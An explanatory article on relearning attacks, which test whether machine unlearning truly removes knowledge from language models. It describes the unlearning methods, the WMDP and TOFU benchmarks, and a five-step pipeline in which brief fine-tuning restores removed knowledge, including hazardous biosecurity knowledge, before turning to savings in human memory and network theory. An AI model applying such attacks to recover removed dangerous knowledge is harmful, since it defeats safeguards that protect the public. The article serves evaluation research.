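# Relearning attacks: how brief fine-tuning restores knowledge removed from AI models

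## Unlearning, fine-tuning and the relearning test

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained AI model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. People want this because European data protection law gives individuals a right to have personal data erased, authors and publishers object to models that recite their books, and developers may not want a public model to answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Many unlearning techniques appear to work, in that the treated model answers questions about the removed subject wrongly or with nonsense. A relearning attack tests whether the knowledge is really gone. The tester briefly trains the unlearned model on more text, asks it the same questions again, and sees whether the old answers return.

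### Gradient steps and fine-tuning

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets these numbers. A program runs text through the model and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the loss that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) use in *TOFU* is an average over the tokens of the answer:

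$$\ell(q,a;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns, and $|a|$ for the length of the answer. To take one gradient step, the program computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Pretraining takes an enormous number of these steps over a large share of the public internet. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen text. Developers make a model unlearn by fine-tuning it, and testers undo the unlearning with more fine-tuning.

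Much fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the existing weights and trains only a correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a correction of rank $r$ to a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs has $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This lets people with modest hardware fine-tune models. But if a developer uses LoRA for unlearning, the original weights remain unchanged, so, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, the procedure cannot truly erase what the model learned.

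### What counts as having forgotten

An unlearning request splits the training data in two. The forget set, $D_f$, holds the material that the model should lose, and the retain set, $D_r$, holds the rest. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, state the goal in one line:

$$\mathcal{U}(M, D_f) \approx \mathcal{A}(D_r)$$

The left side is the unlearned model, produced by applying an unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ to the original model $M$. The right side is the model that the training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ would have produced from the retain set alone. Most papers call this the retrained model, but "never-trained model" is plainer, since what matters is that it never saw the forget set.

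Actually producing that second model would settle the matter. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) calls this exact unlearning, but it takes a great deal of computation. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that pretraining Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics processor time, while the paper's unlearning method took about one. Llama-2-7B is small by current standards, and a developer would have to repeat the full training for every new deletion request. Nearly all unlearning work on large language models is therefore approximate, and the question is how close it comes to exact unlearning.

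It is hard to judge from a model's weights whether it has forgotten something. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no overlap can lead to nearly identical weights, so arriving at the "right" weights does not prove that a model has forgotten anything. With hazardous knowledge, the forget set is also hard to define. A researcher can collect papers on a topic, but can hardly list every page of pretraining text that might have taught the model the same facts.

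### Six standard methods

Write $L(D)$ for the average loss over a dataset $D$. Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training in reverse. It minimizes

$$-L(D_f)$$

so that each step makes the answers in the forget set less probable. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set, to protect everything else:

$$L(D_r) - L(D_f)$$

GA has a well-known defect. A probability can go on shrinking towards zero forever, and its logarithm has no floor, so the procedure never runs out of loss to add. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that GA keeps pushing at a constant rate even on answers the model has already lost, until the model writes gibberish about everything. Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each answer in the forget set as a response that a human judge rejected. It minimizes

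$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows why the method is gentler: the gradient is that of GA multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. With $\beta=1$, once an answer has dropped to a tenth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.18, and it keeps shrinking. The model survives, but NPO also more or less stops working on a fact once the model no longer outputs it, whatever may be left inside.

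SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trains a "student" that starts from the same weights. Let $d(x)$ be the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' output probabilities differ on an input $x$. SCRUB minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[d(x)] + \gamma L(D_r) - \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[d(x)]$$

with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as adjustable constants. The student stays close to the teacher on the retain set and moves away from it on the forget set. These aims interfere, and the loss oscillated when Kurmanji and colleagues pursued both at once, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and passes over the retain set and finishes with extra retain passes.

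Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate numbers $h(x)$ that a chosen layer of the model computes from a text $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ scales it. At that layer, the activations for text from the forget set become something like noise, while those for text from the retain set stay the same. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as a method designed to suppress knowledge. GA and NPO are meant to remove it, though the researchers doubt that either method does.

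Eldan and Russinovich took a different route and replaced the training labels. For every token of the Harry Potter books they wanted the prediction of a model that had never read them. To approximate it, they trained their model further on the books, which gave a "reinforced" copy, and compared the raw scores $v$ that the two models gave to each candidate next token:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

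ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those tokens that further training on the books made more likely. They also had the language model GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic substitutes ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"), and took the baseline predictions from the text with these substitutes swapped in. Fine-tuning on the original books with the resulting generic labels took roughly 150 gradient steps.

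### Three benchmarks and their scores

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose questions close to hazardous knowledge and filtered out the most sensitive ones. They count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. The scorer takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. Guessing scores 25%, so a thoroughly unlearned model should score about the same. Li and colleagues applied CUT, a version of RMU that steers activations along a computed direction instead of a random one, to the open model Zephyr-7B. Its score on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. WMDP is still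 in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, takes the benchmark's collection of topic papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses no dangerous material. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from fine-tuning. Producing a model never trained on the forgotten authors also takes little compute, because the experimenter only has to fine-tune a fresh copy on the remaining ones.

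The simplest TOFU score is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Even a model that has never seen the invented authors can score well above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning, presumably because a fluent reply repeats names and phrases from the question, and 0.98 afterward. A stricter score, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one. Maini and colleagues compute it for every question in the forget set, do the same for a model never trained on that set, and compare the two sets of values with a statistical test. If the p-value is below 0.05, the two models are still distinguishable.

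The third benchmark, WHP, grew out of *Who's Harry Potter?*. Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts based on passages from the books, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by how much familiarity they showed. Explicit names and details counted five times as much as a general wizard theme. After unlearning, the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and the model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball." Some knowledge still leaked, and the model listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their prompts could miss cleverer ways to extract the knowledge, and they published the model so that others could attack it.

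Relearning studies often need measures other than multiple-choice accuracy, because an attacker may want a name, a passage or a usable explanation. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) check for a keyword in the output, compute ROUGE-L against the original passage, or have GPT-4 grade an answer from 1 to 10. For the GPT-4 grading, they remove the four choices from WMDP questions so that the model has to write its own answer. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. After they applied relearning to a model unlearned with RMU, its multiple-choice accuracy recovered but its written answers stayed poor.

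### The relearning pipeline

The procedure of Hu and colleagues is typical:

1. Take an original model and a set of questions that it answers well.
2. Unlearn the forget set, and confirm that the unlearned model now fails those questions.
3. Assemble a relearn set, the text for the next round of training.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the relearn set for a limited number of steps.
5. Put the same questions to the relearned model and compare its score with the scores of the original and unlearned models.

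The fourth step has to stay small, or the test turns into training from scratch. Xu and colleagues therefore make the relearn set the same size as the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the result as accuracy after relearning minus accuracy after unlearning. This gain can be misleading when two unlearning methods leave models at different starting accuracies. A model that rises from 25% to 45% gains twice as much as one that rises from 35% to 45%, but both end at the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore measures recovered knowledge by accuracy after the attack.

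Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the full forget set. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can fine-tune it, and the developer cannot revoke that access. Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service can also upload text and have the company train a private copy of the model on it. The company keeps some control in that case because it could run unlearning again on the customized copy before serving it, as Li and colleagues suggest.

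Fine-tuning can also restore removed knowledge by accident. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), the researchers made a model unlearn a collection of news articles and found that it had become worse at answering questions in general. When they fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions and replies to repair this, its knowledge of the articles returned too. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) calls such cases incidental recovery and tests for them separately from deliberate retraining.

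### Old knowledge or new teaching

If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have survived unlearning in some form that fine-tuning reactivated, or the relearn set may have taught it afresh. Only the first possibility counts against the unlearning method, because any model that can learn can pick up a fact from a text that states it. Hu and colleagues point to an earlier study by Lynch and colleagues in which the relearn set was the first three Harry Potter books and the test prompts included "Harry Potter's friends are", which a model could learn to complete from those books alone.

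A test on one of TOFU's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, shows how to tell the explanations apart. He wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*, and the original model, given a sentence that names the first book, supplies the second. After gradient ascent, it gives "Tensor Law" instead. If a tester then fine-tunes the model on question-answer pairs that mention *Le Petit Sultan* and the title reappears, the result is almost no evidence either way, because the model has just been trained on that title. Hu and colleagues instead used pairs that mention only *Promise by the Seine*, and the model produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. It must have got the title from somewhere other than the relearn set.

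The relearn set might still have given the model enough hints for a good guess. That is very unlikely for an invented French title but quite plausible for a four-choice question, where blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and background reading can rule out a wrong option or two. To test for this on TOFU, Hu and colleagues took a model that had never seen the invented authors and fine-tuned it on the same relearn set. It recovered none of the keywords.

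Researchers have developed four kinds of test to address this problem. The crudest retrains the model on the removed data itself, as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does with TOFU. Because the relearn set contains the answers, the score will rise even if the knowledge was fully removed, and only the speed of the rise could be evidence that some of it remained. A second kind retrains the model on some of the removed facts and tests it on others, as with Al-Kuwaiti's books. This prevents the model from learning the answers during retraining, provided they cannot be inferred from the facts in the relearn set.

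Testers can also leave out the forget set and fine-tune on public or unrelated text. When removed knowledge returns after training on harmless text that does not contain it, researchers call this benign relearning. How unrelated the text is can vary, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) distinguishes text that shares a topic with the forget set from text that shares only its sentence patterns.

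The remaining design fine-tunes two models on the same relearn set: the unlearned model and one that was never trained on the removed material. If the unlearned model reaches a given score in fewer steps, it probably still retains something from its original training. Psychologists apply the same logic to human memory and call the effect savings. The comparison works even when the relearn set contains the answers. However, a never-trained model is easy to produce only when the material is contained, as with 200 invented authors, and nearly impossible to obtain when the knowledge is scattered through an entire pretraining corpus.

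## Savings in human memory experiments

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the savings measure in 1885, in a book of experiments on learning and forgetting in which he was the only subject. He measured how much faster he relearned a list than he had first learned it. This measure can detect memory that a recitation test misses, because a person who cannot recite any of a list may still have kept some of it. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, psychologists usually think that failing to retrieve an idea is poor evidence that it is gone for good, and that people relearn such knowledge faster than they first learned it.

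### Learning the same list twice

Ebbinghaus memorized rows of meaningless syllables, because lines of poetry varied too much in the meanings they evoked. He repeated a row until he could recite it without error, waited, and then learned the same row again to the same standard. If the first round takes an effort $L$, and relearning after a delay $t$ takes $L_t$, savings is

$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}$$

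Researchers can measure the effort in time or repetitions. Suppose a person needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it the next day. The savings are 5/25, or 20%. Savings are 100% if the person still knows the whole list and zero if relearning it takes all 25 repetitions again.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros, then 22, as the only subject. Over 75 days he spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists, each with eight rows of 13 syllables. He spoke the syllables softly at 150 beats per minute and moved on once he could recite a row correctly. Relearning after 20 minutes took an average of 16.26 repetitions, compared with 30.77 for the original learning, a saving of 47%. Relearning after 31 days took 28.23, compared with 29.44, a saving of 4%. The table compares his savings with those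 of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

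All four subjects lost more than half of their savings within an hour and then forgot much more slowly. Murre and Dros think the curves probably jump slightly upward at one day, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

Dros's result at 31 days is the outlier. His savings are slightly higher when computed from time instead of repetitions (9%), but two of the ten lists in that group took him longer to relearn than to learn. One reason is that he was getting slower at learning lists in general, by about 2.67 seconds per list per day, perhaps because he was tired or because earlier lists interfered with later ones. Correcting for this raises the 31-day figure to about 14%, still well below the other three. This is a weakness of the method, because savings compares two learning sessions, so anything that changes how well a person learns will change the result, even if it doesn't affect what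 they remember.

Very easy material leaves little room to measure savings. If someone can learn a row in a single reading, relearning it will also take a single reading, no matter how much they have forgotten. Murre and Dros saw signs of this within the rows. Dros learned the first two and last three syllables quickly on both occasions, and earlier learning helped mainly with the syllables in the middle.

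### Why savings might be a good measure

Psychologists used savings for several decades and then mostly gave it up. Scores were unreliable when subjects had to learn a list perfectly, and subjects needed a lot of practice before their general skill at the task stopped improving. It was also unclear whether 40% savings meant twice as much memory as 20%. Some researchers still use a version that requires a lower score, such as 50% correct, to study how people forget foreign languages.

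Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, argue that the method deserves another look. They prove that savings does not depend on how strongly a person encoded the material in the first place. Their proof assumes that a memory has a single strength, that study raises this strength by a fixed amount $\nu$ per unit of time, and that after a delay $t$ a fraction $f(t)$ remains, whatever the initial strength. Meeting the criterion requires a strength of $\nu L$. After the delay, $\nu L f(t)$ is left, and relearning has to supply the rest:

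$$\nu L=\nu L f(t)+\nu L_t$$

Dividing by $\nu$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{L-L_t}{L}=f(t)$$

The left side is savings, and the right side is the fraction of the memory that remains. Suppose 40% of a memory's strength remains after a day. Someone who needed 10 minutes to learn a list will relearn it in 6, and someone who needed 30 minutes will relearn it in 18, so both save 40% despite their different learning times. Recall scores are not independent of initial strength in this way, since under the same assumptions the probability of recall initially falls faster for a stronger memory.

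Murre and Chessa checked the assumption of steady learning against another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he repeated lists a fixed number of times, from 0 to 64, and relearned them a day later until he could recite them. His savings after a day were 0.337, so if the assumption holds, each second of study on the first day should cut relearning the next day by 0.337 seconds. With no first-day study, he needed 1,270 seconds. The assumption therefore predicts about 837 seconds after 32 repetitions and 403 after 64, and he took 863 and 454. Across all eight conditions, the prediction explains 99.75% of the variance, with no parameters fitted to the data. This is good support for the assumption, but only for one subject learning one kind of material.

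The proof also requires the learning rate to be the same in both rounds. If it changes from $\nu$ to $\nu'$, the same algebra gives

$$Q(t)=1-\frac{\nu}{\nu'}\bigl(1-f(t)\bigr)$$

A person who has retained nothing but now learns twice as fast will show savings of 50%. Ebbinghaus reduced the risk of mistaking faster learning for retention by practicing for a long time before he started the experiment. Comparing relearning with the learning of similar new material also helps. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* describes a man who went back to word lists 67 years after learning them, with half of each list in its original order and half scrambled. Over 15 trials he averaged 2.9 correct words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled one. General skill at learning lists should have helped with both halves, so the gap suggests that some of the old associations had survived, although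 the study does not claim that a result from one person is reliable.

### Relearning part of what was forgotten

Savings applies to material that a person studies again. In 2001, Stone, Hunkin and Hornby asked whether relearning part of something would also bring back the rest. Their participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled computer keyboard, had time to forget them, and then relearned some of the positions. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) reports that the participants also got better at the letters they had not relearned. They recovered less in a control condition where people learned new items instead, so the improvement was not just from getting back into practice. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) explains the effect with network models that spread every association across all of their connections.

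Results from other experiments are mixed. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, cite two treatment studies of surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, as further evidence of recovery. They acknowledge that not every study finds recovery and suggest that differences in materials and tests may explain this. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, compares theories of memory that disagree about recovery and reports a new study. Its results broadly support the pessimistic theories, in which relearning some items makes the others harder to remember.

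Showing people some of the items they have learned can also have the opposite effect, and tends to reduce their recall of the others. This well-known effect is called part-set cueing inhibition. The position of the cues seems to matter. In one experiment that Stone and Jupp describe, people recalled a row of words better when the cue words appeared in their original places than elsewhere. This fits the keyboard result, since each letter on a keyboard has a fixed place.

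*Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition* studied people who had learned a list and were then told to forget it. Seeing at least half of the items again reduced the forgetting, but seeing a quarter of them did not. The reexposure appeared to help only with the items that people saw again. Recovery of unpracticed material may occur in human memory, but it is much less well established than ordinary savings.

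### Suppressed words

Recalling some things can make related things harder to recall. If people study the pair "fruit-orange" and then practice retrieving other fruits, they become worse at recalling "orange". Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. One explanation is that the brain suppresses competing words while retrieving the one it needs, which makes them temporarily inaccessible without erasing them.

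Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008), in *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, tested a prediction of their theory that each memory has a storage strength (how well established it is) and a retrieval strength (how easily it comes to mind at the moment). In their theory, restudying an item helps more when its retrieval strength is low. Suppressed words should therefore gain more from restudy than words that people never forgot, and might even be recalled better afterward.

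In the experiment, 240 students saw 48 pairs of categories and words for one second each. They then completed word stems for other members of some of the categories, and most of them also saw half of the original pairs again. Some students went through several rounds, alternating between retrieval practice and restudy. In the main comparison, students whose last round before the test was retrieval practice recalled 31% of the suppressed words and 36% of the control words. Those whose last round was restudy recalled 45% and 42%. Recall was therefore 14 points higher after restudy for suppressed words and 6 points higher for control words. The difference between these gains was statistically significant, but the suppressed words' 3-point lead after restudy was not (p = 0.07).

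The finding has not held up well. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, from the large 2015 study *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, and records it as a failure. *Relearning can eliminate the effect of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Soares, 2021) later reported two experiments in which restudy removed the disadvantage of the suppressed words, even after three rounds of retrieval practice. This supports the idea that the words were only temporarily inaccessible, but it does not show that forgetting leaves people better off after restudy than if they had never forgotten.

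### Savings in motor learning

Researchers also study savings in movement, where they can measure learning from one attempt to the next. In a typical experiment, a person moves a cursor to a target without seeing their own hand, and the computer rotates the cursor's path by 30 degrees. People gradually learn to reach 30 degrees the other way. The experimenter then gets them to reach normally again, usually by switching off the rotation for a while (a "washout"), and later switches it back on. People show savings if they adapt faster the second time.

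How people lose the adaptation appears to affect how quickly they regain it. Kitago, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation*, trained four groups of ten people on the rotation for 80 trials. One group then made 200 reaches with the rotation off, another made 200 without seeing the cursor, and a third made 200 while the computer kept the cursor on a straight line to the target, so that every attempt looked perfect. The fourth group sat idle for about 12 minutes.

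The three groups that kept moving all returned to their original behavior. Of these, the washout group showed some savings, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0598), while the groups with a hidden or locked cursor showed none. The idle group showed strong savings, but it had never fully lost the adaptation. With ten people per group, the contrast between washout and the other two active conditions is suggestive at best. Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat a return to normal behavior as proof that a memory is either gone or intact.

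Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, found that savings after a washout can occur without a long-term memory of the rotation. Many researchers have used savings to test whether such a memory had formed, because a memory that survived the washout and came back would explain the savings. Hadjiosif and colleagues inserted one-minute pauses to split adaptation into a persistent part, which remained after a pause, and a volatile part, which the pause removed.

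The 40 participants in their first two experiments each went through a short washout of 40 trials and a long one of 800. After the short washout, behavior looked almost normal, but about a quarter of the persistent part remained. Earlier studies with short washouts may therefore have counted leftover adaptation as savings. After 800 trials, the researchers could detect no residue of either part.

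People still showed savings after the long washout, making 81% of the full correction by the tenth trial, compared with 63% when they first met the rotation. The volatile part rose from 22% to 52% of the full correction, while the persistent part was about 10 points lower than the first time. Under nearly all theories that explain savings as a surviving memory, the improvement should have been in the persistent part. In a separate experiment that tested 25 people after 24 hours, however, only the persistent part led to long-term memory.

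The volatile part fades within a minute, so it cannot have lasted through 800 trials. Hadjiosif and colleagues suggest that the first round of training raised the rate at which people learn, which let them rebuild a short-lived memory more quickly. The altered savings formula allows for this, since savings can be high even when $f(t)$ is zero if $\nu'$ is larger than $\nu$. The earlier training had a lasting effect, but fast relearning does not necessarily mean that the old memory trace survived intact.

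A third experiment, with another 40 people, again found savings in the volatile part and none in the persistent part, but it did not reproduce the slower relearning of the persistent part. The researchers attributed the savings to automatic adaptation rather than deliberate aiming, but the task prompted so little deliberate aiming that they could hardly have detected savings there. All of these experiments involved reaching movements, so they don't show whether Ebbinghaus's savings on syllables came from surviving memories, faster learning, or both.

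## Small networks and theorems on recovery from partial relearning

Researchers can record every weight of an artificial neural network before and after it forgets, but they can't directly inspect what survives in a person's memory. In the 1980s, they began using small networks to study whether retraining a network on a few of the facts it had lost would also bring back the rest. In early simulations it did, but later proofs showed that the result depends on how the network forgot.

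### Restoring a set by rehearsing part of it

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, built a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They trained it to map 100 random strings of ten binary digits to other random strings, and after 1,300 passes through the set it had learned all of them. They then trained it for 400 passes on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which increased its errors on the original 100. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs. During the early passes, the error on the other 50 fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and tested the remaining 90.

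Since the pairs were random, the network could not have worked out the missing answers from the retrained ones. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pair depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many pairs. Learning the five new pairs shifted these weights, and retraining on some of the old pairs pushed them back towards their earlier values, which helped the network recall the other old pairs too. They compare the network to an out-of-focus camera. One blurred photograph of a known scene is enough to work out a correction that sharpens photographs of any other scene.

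They also calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, with no hidden units and with random noise added to its weights. A gradient step on one pair moves the weights in some direction, and a step on another pair moves them in a different one. For random inputs made of zeros and ones, the expected cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.25, however many inputs the network has. Retraining on 50 pairs adds up 50 such directions. An unretrained pair benefits from 50 partial overlaps, while a retrained pair benefits from its own direction and 49 overlaps. The ratio of the two improvements is therefore

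$$\frac{50\times 0.25}{1+49\times 0.25}=\frac{12.5}{13.25}\approx 0.94$$

With 10 retrained pairs, the same formula gives 0.77. These figures apply only to the first steps, because the transfer shrinks as retraining continues. If the input values average zero, two random inputs to a large network are nearly perpendicular, and retraining one pair does very little for any other single pair. However, larger networks can hold more pairs, so retraining a fixed share of them means retraining more pairs, which makes up for the smaller effect of each.

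### Savings in networks

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied Ebbinghaus's savings measure to networks. They were responding to McCloskey and Cohen's finding that a network could learn sums involving the number 1 and then lose nearly all of them while learning sums involving 2. Their own network, with 50 hidden units, showed the same loss. It solved all 16 "ones" problems at first, but only 2.8 on average after five passes through the "twos".

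To test whether the network had retained more than its answers showed, they gave it 40 passes through the twos and then retrained it on a mixture of ones and "threes", which were new to it. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. This fast rebound alone would have been a poor measure of retention, because the network did about as well on the threes over those five passes, perhaps by drawing on what it had already learned about addition. The savings appeared only over the first 25 passes, when it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. For networks trained on both sets from scratch, neither set was easier, so the difference probably came from the earlier training. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* reports that other researchers of the period also measured forgetting by savings.

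Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026), in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, looked for the trace that survives after learning is reversed. They trained 40 networks of 128 units each to move a simulated arm, then to compensate for a force that pushed the arm sideways. A long washout without the force returned the networks' movements to within 0.1 mm of the original paths. When the force came back, the networks strayed less at first and adapted faster than they had the first time, an effect called savings. Networks that had first trained against the opposite force showed no savings, so general practice at adapting does not explain the effect.

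Shahbazi and colleagues found that the first round of training had shifted the units' activity before each movement, and that this shift outlasted the washout. Pushing the activity further in the same direction increased savings, while pushing it the other way reduced or eliminated them. Larger networks also showed savings more often. The share was about 80% for networks with 256 units, but could fall close to chance for those with fewer than 32. The researchers think that a larger network has room to preserve information about an old task without disturbing the current one.

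### Learning something unrelated

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether the retraining has to include any of the old material. They used Hinton and Plaut's design, with 100 random pairs, but after damaging the weights they trained the network on five new pairs. They repeated this for 380 combinations of damage and new pairs.

When the damage came from learning five other pairs, performance on the original 100 improved in 63.4% of runs after one pass, but in fewer than half after the fifth. When it came from random noise of a similar size, performance improved in 65.3% of runs after one pass and remained better in more than half for all 50 passes. All the runs used the same original set of pairs, so they are not 380 independent tests. The percentages also count any improvement, however small.

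Harvey and Stone explain the effect geometrically, treating the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Damage moves this point to a random place on a sphere centered on its original position, and new training then moves it towards some distant destination. In a space with many dimensions, a straight path from there to the destination almost always passes through the inside of the sphere first, so the weights briefly get closer to their original position. Real training does not follow straight lines, and the observed effect was weaker than this argument predicts. Hinton suggested to them that the effect might instead be related to the statistical phenomenon of shrinkage. Training on anything may make the network's outputs less extreme, which can lower the squared error without restoring any particular memory.

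The first of these experiments is the closer parallel to unlearning, because both damage a model through training. The improvement in that experiment faded within a few passes, so a small early gain after training on unrelated material is weak evidence that a relearning attack has worked.

Recovery can also be confused with generalization. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) defines recovery as improvement that depends on the original learning, and generalization as improvement that doesn't. Atkins and Murre found that networks with hidden units showed recovery even where there was no generalization. When they varied the learning conditions, the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back towards their old values, which supports Hinton and Plaut's explanation.

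Atkins and Murre did not find recovery without generalization in networks that lacked hidden units. Stone and Jupp later proved that it can happen in these networks too, if they have at least as many weights as associations to learn.

### Why relearning one association helps another

The proof is easiest to follow with two associations. Take a network with one output and no hidden units, whose output for an input $x$ is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. With weights $w_0$, it has learned to output $d_1$ for the input $x_1$ and $d_2$ for the input $x_2$. Both inputs have length one, and their overlap $c=x_1\cdot x_2$ is zero if they are perpendicular and close to 1 if they are nearly identical.

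Suppose forgetting adds a random vector $v$ to the weights, with independent entries that have mean zero and variance $s^2$. The answer to $x_1$ is then wrong by $v\cdot x_1$, so its expected squared error is $s^2$.

Now retrain the network on the second association only. Every gradient step moves the weights along $x_2$, and training ends at the nearest point where the answer to $x_2$ is correct again:

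$$w_2=w_0+v-(v\cdot x_2)\,x_2$$

At this point, the error on the first association is

$$w_2\cdot x_1-d_1=v\cdot x_1-c\,(v\cdot x_2)$$

The first term has variance $s^2$, the second has variance $c^2s^2$, and the covariance of $v\cdot x_1$ and $v\cdot x_2$ is $cs^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$s^2-2c^2s^2+c^2s^2=s^2(1-c^2)$$

With an overlap of 0.6, relearning the second association removes 36% of the expected error on the first. The targets $d_1$ and $d_2$ do not appear in the result, so it holds even if the two answers are unrelated. The sign of the overlap $c$ makes no difference either. The noise tends to push the two answers in the same direction when $c$ is positive and in opposite directions when it is negative, and the correction follows the same pattern, so it reduces the expected error on the first answer in both cases.

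In 2007, Stone and Jupp proved the general version of this result. Relearning $n_2$ associations in a network with $n$ weights cancels the part of the noise that lies in $n_2$ of the $n$ dimensions. If the inputs are random, the expected error on each of the other associations falls by the fraction $n_2/n$. In their simulations with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations removed about half the error on the rest, with little variation between runs. With only two weights and two associations, relearning one improves the other with a probability of 0.68. This probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if the number of associations grows with it. The effect is small when weights greatly outnumber associations. For example, relearning 90 associations in a network with 1,000 weights removes only 9% of the error on the others.

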